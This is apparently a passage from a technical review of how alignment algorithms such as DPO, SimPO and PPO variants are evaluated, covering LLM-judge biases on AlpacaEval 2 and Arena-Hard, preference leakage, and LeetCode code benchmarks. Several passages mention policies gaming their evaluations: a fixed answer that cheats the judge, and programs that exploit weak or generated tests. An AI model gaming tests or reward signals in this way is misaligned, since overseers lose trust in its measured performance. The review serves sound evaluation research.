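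Yang and colleagues scored their method on AlpacaEval 2 with seven margin settings, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 26.3% to 34.0%. The best setting was 0.25, which they also used in their main experiments. The win rate was 1.4 points lower at 0.20 and 2.6 points lower at 0.30, and each of these differences is at least twice as large as their published lead over SimPO. They don't explain how they first chose 0.25.

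### Starting from an aligned model

Meta had already aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the recipe's usual starting point. Meng and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the released instruction-tuned models had received only supervised fine-tuning or the full process with reinforcement learning. This earlier training contributes a great deal to the final score. Before the recipe's preference training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, higher than the 22.0% that SimPO reached from a Llama model that had received only public fine-tuning.

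Matrenok and colleagues warn that earlier reinforcement learning can also hide damage from later training. Suppose Meta had rewarded its model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the model had learned to write out its working. A second round of training on chat preferences may weaken that habit if the reward model gives high scores to brisk, confident answers. The maths score would then fall, but the AlpacaEval 2 score would rise because that benchmark contains mostly simple requests. The new model might still be better at maths than an ordinary fine-tuned one, so the experimenter would notice the loss only by testing the starting model too.

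Something like this happened in the SimPO experiments. Almost every method except ORPO lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, in at least one set-up. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam questions, declined slightly, while truthfulness improved. Meng and colleagues are unsure why the maths scores fell, but suggest the training data, the settings, or a mismatch between the chat templates in training and testing as possible causes.

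They could see the drop because they ran the starting models on the same tests. Gupta and colleagues tested their Mistral and Llama models on commonsense reasoning and truthfulness, and AlphaPO scored slightly higher than SimPO. Those results don't include the starting models, so we can't tell from them whether either method made the models worse.

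## Judge bias that the length correction leaves, from 2024

The length-controlled win rate corrects only for length bias, and Dubois and colleagues do not claim to correct other biases a language-model judge may have. A bias that raises every model's score equally does not change a ranking of alignment algorithms. But a bias that helps one algorithm more than another can determine which ranks higher, since the gap between DPO variants is often three points or less.

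### What remains of the length effect

The correction hasn't fully removed the effect of length either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a Llama-3-8B model trained to obey word limits scored between 23% and 29% when only the limit changed. That six-point difference is larger than most of SimPO's leads over DPO, so the typical length of a model's answers can matter about as much as the choice between those two algorithms.

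The paper argues that many requests have no single correct length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper's benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, therefore adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. Three strong models answer each instruction, and the shortest answer sets the limit and serves as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest with the baseline.

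Padding an answer no longer helps on this test, but keeping within the length limit matters a great deal. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, plain DPO won 4.6% of the comparisons and broke the limit on 66% of the instructions. DPO with a length penalty won 7.7% and broke the limit on 45%. Among the answers that stayed within the limit, the two methods won 13% and 14%, so nearly all of the difference in their overall win rates came from how often they followed the limit.

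### Matching the lengths instead

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ask why longer answers win. They split an answer's quality, as the judge sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\;\propto\; D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the answer, $x$ the instruction and $e$ the judge. Desirability, $D_e$, is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass, $H_e$, is the amount of information in the answer, which the team measures by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the instruction). It usually grows with length. The two parts have different units, so the formula is more useful for guiding experiments than for calculation.

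The experiments changed one part at a time. Pasting GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Prompts for biased, illogical or toxic answers also lowered the win rate, although the information mass stayed about the same. Asking for more detail raised both the information mass and the win rate. So the judge doesn't reward length alone, and an algorithm that makes a model repeat itself should lower that model's win rate. A prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50.0% to 70.2%.

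Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline instead of adjusting the scores. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a tested answer with the reference from the same band. The researchers also asked people to judge three sets of GPT-4 Turbo's answers against both the usual baseline and the length-matched one.

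| Prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo | Usual baseline: people (%) | Usual baseline: judge, raw (%) | Usual baseline: judge, length-controlled (%) | Matched baseline: people (%) | Matched baseline: judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the large gaps between the length-controlled scores and the human ones that the length correction is unreliable. That comparison is not quite fair, because people saw answers of unequal length, while the corrected score estimates the result at equal length. Human verdicts on length-matched answers are a better basis for comparison. Measured against them, the corrected score is 5.6 points too high for the concise prompt, 1.9 too low for the detailed one and 9.5 too low for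 the third. The last error affects the ranking, since the corrected score puts those answers slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones, while people preferred them even at similar length.

Length affected human preferences about as much as the judge's. When the prompt asked for detailed rather than concise answers, the human win rate rose by 51 points and the judge's raw win rate by 50. This supports the original decision not to correct the score for length, at least when longer answers contain more information.

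In AdapAlpaca, two answers in the same band can still differ by almost 200 words. A 900-word reference answer to a simple question is also probably padded, so a long-winded model may be compared against a weak answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes an answer can change length without losing quality.

AdapAlpaca compares answers of matched length, which makes it possible to check how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. In Tülu 2 models of three sizes, DPO lengthened the average answer from about 190 words to about 275. It raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and the win rate on AdapAlpaca by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0. Win rates this low are easier to compare in log-odds, and on that scale matching the lengths removed between a third and a half of the gain. The rest of the gain comes from the judge preferring something other than length.

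### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer text it wrote. Dubois and colleagues looked at this briefly by scoring five models with three judges, using GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline each time.

| Tested model | Judge: Mistral Large (%) | Judge: Claude 3 Opus (%) | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.5 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
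| Mistral Large | 45.5 | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 34.3 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both other models above itself. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

The gaps between models vary much more from judge to judge than the order does. Mistral Large leads the June 2023 GPT-4 by 2.5 points with an OpenAI judge, by 7.7 with Claude, and by 11.2 when Mistral Large is the judge. We would expect this pattern if judges favour models from their own family, though five models are too few to be sure. A shift of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two DPO variants if it affected one more than the other.

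GPT-4 Turbo's preference for its own style shouldn't directly bias a comparison between two versions of Llama, because neither is the judge. The preference would favour the baseline, and both versions would lose points. The risk of bias comes from the training data, because a model can learn the judge's style from text written by the judge or a related model.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this indirect route in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each set of answers, making each large model the "teacher" of one "student". They then compared the students in pairs, with the students' own teachers as judges.

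The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

$W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $\bar W_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If two students are evenly matched on average, a score of 18.4% means that each teacher gives its own student a win rate of about 59% and the other teacher gives the same student about 41%.

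With Mistral 7B students, the AlpacaEval 2 bias score was 19.8% for Llama and Gemini and similar for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only 1.4% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. The low score for GPT-4o and Llama complicates the conclusion that judges favor their own students. These two judges may prefer similar answers, so that neither gives its own student an advantage over the other's. Or Gemini may account for most of the bias, since the score averages over two judges and can be high when only one of them is biased.

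The next table shows how the effect depends on the link between the training data and the judge. All rows use GPT-4o and Gemini models, with Mistral 7B students.

| Source of the training signal | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 18.4 | 28.7 |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for the same instructions | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for other instructions | 26.3 | 18.3 |
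| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| The judge chose between two answers, for DPO | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| No training: the judge's answers served as examples in the prompt | −1.1 | −4.2 |

The DPO row is the most relevant to the standard recipe, in which a model labels pairs but doesn't write the answers. Its AlpacaEval 2 score is small, and the negative scores in the last row suggest that random variation can be this large. Fine-tuning on text that the judge wrote has a far greater effect. So if one algorithm learns from answers written by GPT-4 and another from the model's own samples, the difference in their win rates could come from the source of the text.

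Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. The judges could hardly tell which answers came from their own students, with accuracies near chance. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student, out of three, 82% of the time, so the answers do carry a recognisable stamp. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style but keep their meaning, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format lowered it to 9.8%. (The judge from Google was Gemini 2.0 in this experiment.)

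The team then tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged. For each, they calculated the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from a related model minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the other answer. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. This requires examples on which the bias is already known, and published AlpacaEval 2 scores don't include such an adjustment.

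### Style against substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether a judge's verdicts track qualities that researchers can check against known answers. They used Arena-Hard rather than AlpacaEval 2, but both benchmarks have the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as their standard judge. For comparison, they combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which together contain about 152,000 questions.

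In one experiment, each of four judges had to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These numbers don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because each judge gave all its ratings in a single reply, and its general impression may have influenced each of them.

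A second experiment is better evidence about causes. The team altered all of one model's answers in a particular way and measured how much of its score the model lost. Putting one wrong fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, shortening the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making the tone obnoxious and sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge had been told not to favour longer responses. The comparison is still somewhat unfair, since sarcasm spoils a whole answer, while a reader can easily miss one false statement. The experiment also has no human verdicts on the altered answers, so it can't show whether people would have been stricter about the facts.

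The most useful result for ranking alignment algorithms is a smaller one from the appendix. Feuer and colleagues took a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on chat data and trained it further on UltraFeedback with five methods.

| Method | Arena-Hard (judge) | Instruction following | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 |
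| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 |
| No preference training | 4.4 | 41.4 | 23.2 |

The judge's ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking on both other measures, with a Spearman correlation of −0.9. The instruction-following scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so most of those gaps could be chance. The margin for world knowledge is only about 0.5 points, and ORPO's 2.3-point lead over IPO is well outside it. The judge's top three methods are too close on world knowledge to separate.

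Five methods and one dataset are too few to establish a general rule. The paper gives two different Arena-Hard scores for the starting model, 4.4 and 9.2, so the size of the gains is uncertain. One possible explanation is that the models trained with IPO and DPO moved further from the starting model at the chosen settings, improving in style but losing factual knowledge. The ranking would then partly reflect the settings, as it can when experimenters compare algorithms at a single value of $\beta$.

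Chat benchmarks are meant to predict what people prefer, and people care about style as well as accuracy. Feuer and colleagues' figures support this. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with the votes on Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The human votes correlated at only 0.68 and 0.65 with those tests. So part of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the test results comes from human preferences, and a judge that predicted those preferences better wouldn't close it. An experimenter who wants to claim that an algorithm makes a model more accurate or safer has to test accuracy or safety.

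Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that someone deliberately gaming the benchmark could get a high length-controlled win rate with a fixed answer unrelated to the question. Anyone who read a few of the answers would notice, so this is mainly a danger for public leaderboards that nobody checks by hand.

### Whether the biases cancel

Researchers who rank algorithms by AlpacaEval 2 can accept that the judge is biased and still argue that the bias cancels. Both policies start from the same model and learn from the same pairs, so the judge should overrate both equally. To see when this works, write the judge's preference for an answer, in log-odds, as its real quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ for some feature $s$, such as headings and bullet points. The apparent lead of policy A over policy B is then

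$$(q_A-q_B)+b\,(s_A-s_B)$$

The bias cancels out of the comparison only if the two policies show the feature equally often. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and each would win half of its comparisons without the feature. A bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate to 62% on answers that have it. If 60% of both policies' answers have the feature, both score 57.3%, which is too high but correctly ranks them as equal. If only 30% of B's answers have it, B scores 53.7%, and A leads by 3.7 points without being better. That lead would pass a paired significance test with 805 instructions, because such a test accounts only for chance.

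Sharing a base model and data makes the feature levels more similar but not equal. Algorithms differ in how far they move the policy and in which differences between the preferred and rejected answers they amplify. Length is the only feature that most papers report, and it varies. Contrastive preference optimisation produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's from the same model and preference pairs. The five methods in Feuer and colleagues' table also shared a starting model and a dataset, yet the judge and the knowledge tests ranked them in nearly opposite orders. This would be surprising if the judge's errors had cancelled and its scores depended heavily on knowledge.

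Dubois and colleagues point out that an experimenter can control for other features, such as the presence of lists, by adding them to the length regression and setting their differences to zero in the same way. This works only for features that somebody has thought of and can count, and it also removes any real benefit of a well-placed list. An experimenter can also check for bias by repeating the comparison with judges from different families. If the lead shrinks or changes sign, at least one judge has a relevant bias, but the judges may still share a bias if the lead stays the same.

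### When the labeller and the judge share a taste

In the standard recipe, a reward model such as ArmoRM or PairRM chooses the training pairs. In many popular preference datasets, the judgements came from GPT-4, so a reward model trained on them learns to predict those judgements. The algorithm then fits the reward model's labels, and a GPT-4 judge scores the result. In that case the win rate, like the training reward, mostly measures how thoroughly the algorithm has optimised its target, and it is no longer an independent check.

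Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that reward models and judges have similar preferences. They used ten common reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, and the GPT-4 judge ranked them in the same order.

The leakage score compares one judge with another, so it detects only biases that GPT-4o and Gemini don't share. If both judges score long, polished answers higher, both students learn to write them, both judges reward both students, and the leakage score stays at zero. DPO's low score therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias, even though the judge chose the preferred answers itself and still showed little bias toward its own student. Detecting a bias that all the models share requires human verdicts or questions with known answers.

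This makes it hard to interpret one of the larger effects in the DPO literature. With Llama, DPO scored eight points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on ArmoRM's labels than on PairRM's. ArmoRM may recognise good answers more reliably, or its preferences may be closer to the judge's, and AlpacaEval 2 scores can't show which. Similarly, an algorithm that beats another on identical labels may have learned more of what makes an answer good, or more of the labeller's biases.

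### Small models said to rival GPT-4

In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert objected to papers in which 7-billion-parameter models scored as well as GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. He argued that preference training could not make the small models of that time as good as GPT-4, so the scores had to be wrong. His examples included a paper on Direct Nash Optimization and the Mistral models from Snorkel and Contextual, which both fell down the leaderboard after the length correction.

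Lambert calls this pattern the chattiness paradox. Methods such as DPO improve models in ways that people value, but many developers push them too far, and the AlpacaEval score keeps rising without a proportional gain on Chatbot Arena. His explanation is close to the shared-taste problem. GPT-4 rates the training answers and tends to score long ones in its own style higher, so most of the preferred answers come from OpenAI's models or resemble their output, while many of the rejected ones come from weaker models. Training then makes text like the preferred answers more probable and text like the rejected ones less probable. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a model can change a lot while staying close to its starting point on the prompts where developers measure the distance.

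The best reply starts from Lambert's own concession that style has real value for readers. He cites Starling Beta, a small model that rose ten places on Chatbot Arena after training with a reward model and PPO. Its answers became longer, and people liked them better. The Gemma model trained with SimPO also rose in the human voting.

These cases show that a higher win rate can go with a real improvement, but they don't make the win rate an accurate measure of human preference. Taken literally, the Gemma model's 72.4% would mean that people prefer its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on almost three requests in four, yet 24 models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval's simple instructions, which leave little room for a stronger model to do better, probably explain part of the discrepancy. The human votes also compare the SimPO model with its starting point, not with a DPO model trained on the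 same pairs, so they are evidence for the recipe as a whole but not for ranking SimPO above DPO.

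## LeetCode problems as a test of alignment algorithms, from 2024

An algorithm can raise its score from a reward model or a language-model judge by exploiting their errors. Coding problems require neither, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the correct one, so a confident tone or added headings don't affect the result.

Having a judge only read the code is a poor substitute for running it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight language models judged whether functions were correct. When they wrongly accepted a function, the most common reason was that they had missed a bug (37% of cases).

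LeetCode suits this kind of test because it labels its problems easy, medium or hard and adds new ones through regular contests. Each contest problem has a date, so experimenters can look for problems newer than a model's training data.

### The contest sets of 2024

The Chinese company DeepSeek released an early set of LeetCode problems with its open coding models. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes 180 contest problems from July 2023 to January 2024, with 100 tests each. The model receives the problem statement and a code template, and the score is pass@1, which counts only programs that pass every test.

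The LeetCode set separated models that scored similarly on HumanEval, whose Python problems are older and shorter. DeepSeek's instruction-tuned models with 6.7 and 33 billion parameters scored 78.6% and 79.3% on HumanEval, but 19.4% and 27.8% on LeetCode. However, the LeetCode scores are based on few solved problems. Asking the smaller model to write an outline before the code raised its score to 21.1%, a gain of three problems. It solved five more medium problems and two fewer hard ones.

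For *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a problem set similar to DeepSeek's, but used it to rank training methods rather than finished models. One of the methods was their own, policy-filtration PPO (PF-PPO). They had noticed that a reward model's scores for programs are more reliable when they are very high or very low than when they are moderate. In PF-PPO, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and PPO trains on a filtered selection. The "best-random" version uses the top answer half the time and a random other answer the rest. The "best-worst" version uses the top and bottom answers equally often.

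Their test set has 160 problems, again with 100 tests each, from LeetCode's weekly contests between July 2022 and January 2024. They started from DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to LeetCode problems, and then applied each method.

| Method | LeetCode pass@1 (%) | HumanEval pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after fine-tuning | 15.2 | 74.2 |
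| PF-PPO, top answer only | 16.8 | 75.8 |
| RAFT | 17.8 | 76.9 |
| KTO | 22.4 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 23.0 | 78.4 |
| IPO | 23.2 | 78.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 | 78.1 |
| Standard PPO | 25.2 | 78.1 |
| PPO with several answers per prompt | 29.8 | 80.2 |
| BOND | 30.0 | 80.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 30.4 | 82.4 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 33.0 | 82.9 |

RAFT and BOND train the policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on fresh answers from the latest model.

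In the HumanEval experiment, PF-PPO and PPO with several answers per prompt reached similar reward-model scores, but running the programs showed that PF-PPO solved more problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less overoptimisation.

Many of the gaps in the LeetCode column are too small to distinguish from chance. With 160 problems and a pass@1 of 30%, the standard error is 3.6 points, so a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 needs a lead of about 7 points to show a significant difference. The best version of PF-PPO exceeds that with a 10.0-point lead over DPO. Its lead over PPO with several answers per prompt is 3.2 points, or about five problems, which could be chance.

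The way scores were selected adds to the uncertainty. For every method, Zhang and colleagues report the best score from five passes through the prompts, chosen on the benchmark itself. This inflates all the scores, especially for methods whose results fluctuate most. *RLEF* (2024), which trains models with feedback from running their code, avoids the problem by using 117 competition problems to choose models and settings and another 165 to report results.

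PPO and DPO also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. For LeetCode, the team collected preference pairs on 400 problems. DPO, IPO and KTO trained directly on those pairs, while the PPO methods used them to train a reward model and then trained on new answers to 1,000 problems. PPO may have done better because it is a better algorithm for code, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or because it trained on more than twice as many problems.

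PF-PPO's advantage in coding did not carry over to a broader test, in which the team trained a different model, Doubao-25k, on a mixture of tasks. PF-PPO beat standard PPO by 2.3 points on logic and 1.1 on mathematics, but scored 0.2 points lower on 3,933 coding questions. This doesn't refute the LeetCode result, because both the model and the training mixture had changed, but it does show that a large lead on 160 contest problems is weak evidence of a general advantage in coding.

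### How LeetCodeDataset was built

The two contest sets are small, and neither comes with a large matching set of training problems. LeetCodeDataset, from 2025, is larger and includes such a set. At the end of March 2025, LeetCode had about 3,505 problems, 3,115 of which accepted Python solutions. Xia and colleagues collected the statement, difficulty, topic tags and starter code for these 3,115, and estimated each problem's release date from LeetCode's contest dates.

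They then found reference solutions in public code repositories and submitted them to LeetCode to confirm that they passed its tests. Unchecked solutions can be wrong. When *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) tried to generate tests for 32,500 problems from other sources, every supposedly correct program was wrong for 6.6% of them.

Next, Xia and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs for each function. The first inputs were often too simple, so they prompted it again for more complex ones, and repeated both steps until they had an average of more than 100 inputs per problem. They then ran the reference solution on every input and recorded what it returned as the expected output.

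For example, one problem gives an arithmetic progression with an inner value removed, such as 5, 7, 11, 13, and asks for the missing value. If the language model proposes the input 2, 4, 8, 10, the reference solution returns 6, and this input and output form a test. If the model also wrote the outputs, many would be wrong. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) checked 1,039 model-written tests for a benchmark called APPS and found that only 75.6% had the right output, so a correct program would fail the rest.

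The procedure worked for 2,869 problems, 92% of those available in Python. It left out problems that require several functions, because they need special checking code. Problems released after 1 July 2024 form the test set, and earlier ones are used for training.

Xia and colleagues tested six models on 256 problems from the later period. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-Plus are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

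| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.4 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| QwQ-Plus | 92.6 | 62.9 | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.0 | 54.3 | 23.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81.5 | 32.8 | 10.5 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 31.9 | 14.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 74.1 | 25.0 | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The overall score depends on the mix of difficulties. The published percentages imply that the test set has 54 easy, 116 medium and 86 hard problems, so about a third are hard, compared with a quarter of the whole collection. GPT-4o scored 35.5%, but with the same success rate at each difficulty, it would score 39% on a test set with the collection's mix. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same problems, or at least from the same mix of difficulties.

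Small models, which most papers on alignment algorithms use, score much lower. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on six sets of solutions, and its LeetCode pass@1 ranged from 10.9% to 16.4%. Replacing human-written solutions to the training problems with model-written ones raised the HumanEval score from 55.5% to 79.9%, but raised the LeetCode score only from 10.9% to 12.5%, a gain of four problems. When a model fails seven in eight LeetCode problems, its score there can change little even if its score on easier problems changes a lot.

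### Whole problems or partial credit

The test-case pass rate gives such models credit for programs that work on some inputs. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the program for problem $i$ passes test $j$, and 0 if it fails. With $n$ problems and $m_i$ tests for problem $i$, the two measures are

$$\text{pass rate}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}c_{ij},\qquad \text{pass@1}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}c_{ij}$$

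The product is 1 only if the program passes every test, so pass@1 can never exceed the pass rate.

Suppose a problem asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and the right answer is False in 60 of its 100 tests. A program that always returns False passes those 60 tests without attempting to solve the problem. It scores 0.6 on the pass rate and 0 on pass@1.

Pass@1 and the pass rate can also rank algorithms differently. If model A solves 30 of 100 problems and its other programs all crash, it scores 30% on both. If model B solves 20 and passes half the tests on each of the other 80, it scores 20% on pass@1 and 60% on the pass rate. B's 80 failed programs may be nearly right or may be guesses like the one above, and the averages don't distinguish these cases.

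Matrenok and colleagues chose the pass rate for their LeetCode experiment mainly because of edge cases. Problem statements often don't specify what a function should return for unusual inputs, but the tests require one particular answer for them. A sound program can therefore fail a single arbitrary test, and under pass@1 the whole problem then counts as a failure.

The way LeetCodeDataset computes its outputs could easily produce tests like this. The arithmetic progression problem guarantees at least three values. If the language model supplied a list of only two, the reference solution might still return a number, and the test would then require every other program to return the same number.

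Their other reason is specific to QRPO, whose theory assumes that rewards are approximately continuous. Partial credit also helps any method that learns from pairs. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, two random attempts have different pass-or-fail results only 18% of the time. The other 82% of pairs would be ties and give no preference, but the share of tests passed can still rank a program that passes 70 tests above one that passes 20.

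A policy trained on the pass rate can raise its score simply by learning which answer is most common. An experimenter can check for this by also reporting pass@1 on the same programs. If the pass rate rises while pass@1 stays flat, the policy's programs are passing more tests without solving more problems.

### Problems the model has already seen

LeetCode problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model may have memorised the answers. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) looked for this contamination by sorting problems by release date. The benchmark had 511 problems published on three contest sites between May 2023 and May 2024, including 235 from LeetCode.

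DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model had a sharply lower pass@1 on LeetCode problems released after August 2023. GPT-4o's pass@1 was lower on problems released after October 2023, around its stated training cutoff, and Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored lower on those released after January 2024. These different dates make it more likely that each model had seen the older problems in training, since an increase in difficulty should have lowered all three models' scores from the same date.

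*DeepSeek-Coder* similarly warns that contamination can't be ruled out for its own contest set. Both GPT-4 Turbo and the DeepSeek models scored higher on the contests of July and August 2023 than on later ones.

The set used for PF-PPO is more exposed to contamination because it begins in July 2022. According to *DeepSeek-Coder*, the pretraining data included code written up to February 2023, so the starting model could have seen solutions to problems from the first seven of the set's nineteen months. All the methods started from that model, so memorised solutions probably raised all their scores. But contamination could affect the ranking if one method made the model better at recalling solutions and another made it better at working them out.

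LeetCodeDataset's July 2024 split prevents a model from training on the test problems if all its training data, including any used for later fine-tuning, ends before then. Xia and colleagues also compared results month by month. GPT-4o's August 2024 version had almost no chance to see the test problems, and its monthly scores followed a similar curve to those of two later models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max. Xia and colleagues attribute the fluctuations mainly to changes in problem difficulty.

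The split no longer works for most models released in 2026. The newest test problems date from March 2025, and a model trained on later web data may have seen all of them. The dataset is also public and includes reference solutions. Anyone starting from such a model needs newer problems. LeetCode adds about 350 a year, and Xia and colleagues recommend testing on those from the past 6 to 12 months, or about 175 to 350 problems. At a pass@1 of 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 points with 175 problems and 2.4 points with 350. A shorter window lowers the risk of contamination but makes small differences between algorithms harder to detect.

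### Wrong programs that pass

LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, as *VeriContest* (2026) notes, so the builders of these benchmarks have to generate substitutes. A program that passes the substitutes may still be wrong. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) submitted model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

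LiveCodeBench had an average of 19 tests for each LeetCode problem. LeetCodeDataset has more than five times as many, so its error rate is probably lower. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, because more tests catch more mistakes. But Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong programs may still pass their tests, which lack extremely complex inputs and are unevenly distributed.

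Adding tests can cause correct programs to be rejected. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect programs that pass every test, on 257 problems. Extra generated tests cut the average rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of the problems they also rejected some programs that had been used as examples of correct solutions. Some of those tests were too slow, ambiguous or outside the problem's specification.

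To see what this does to a ranking, treat the tests as a classifier, as *AetherCode* (2025) proposes. Let $p$ be the share of a model's programs that are really correct, $t$ the share of correct programs that pass, and $f$ the false-positive rate. The measured pass@1 is

$$\hat p = p\,t+(1-p)\,f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for models A and B, the measured gap is $(p_A-p_B)(t-f)$, so weak tests shrink the gap but can't reverse it. With $t=1$ and $f=0.0827$, true rates of 30% and 20% become measured rates of 35.8% and 26.6%.

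The two models' wrong programs may pass at different rates. If B's pass 20% of the time and A's still pass 8.27% of the time, B scores 36.0% and narrowly beats A, even though A solves 50% more problems. This could happen if B's algorithm trained against generated tests and learned to make mistakes that those tests miss. A policy can exploit weaknesses in tests just as it can exploit a reward model, even though a program's score doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

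The official tests of programming contests also miss some errors. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used coding agents to write new tests and found 589 faulty submissions that official suites had accepted. LeetCode's approval of a reference solution is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the solution is correct.

More tests per problem don't make up for having few problems, either. *LeetCode-Contest*, another public dataset, has an average of 644 tests per problem but only 80 problems, so a pass@1 of 30% would have a standard error of 5.1 points even if every verdict were correct.

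### Slow programs and short puzzles

A LeetCode problem usually states how large its inputs can be, and a solution has to be fast enough to handle them. A program that compares every pair of numbers in a list makes about half a million comparisons for 1,000 numbers and five billion for 100,000, but it still passes if the tests contain only short lists. Xia and colleagues say that catching slow programs requires tests tailored to each algorithm, which would take manual work on every problem, so LeetCodeDataset doesn't include them.

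Its inputs are probably too small to expose many slow programs, because a language model is unlikely to write out a list of 100,000 numbers. LiveCodeBench and *VeriContest* instead have the model write a short program that can generate inputs as large as the problem allows.

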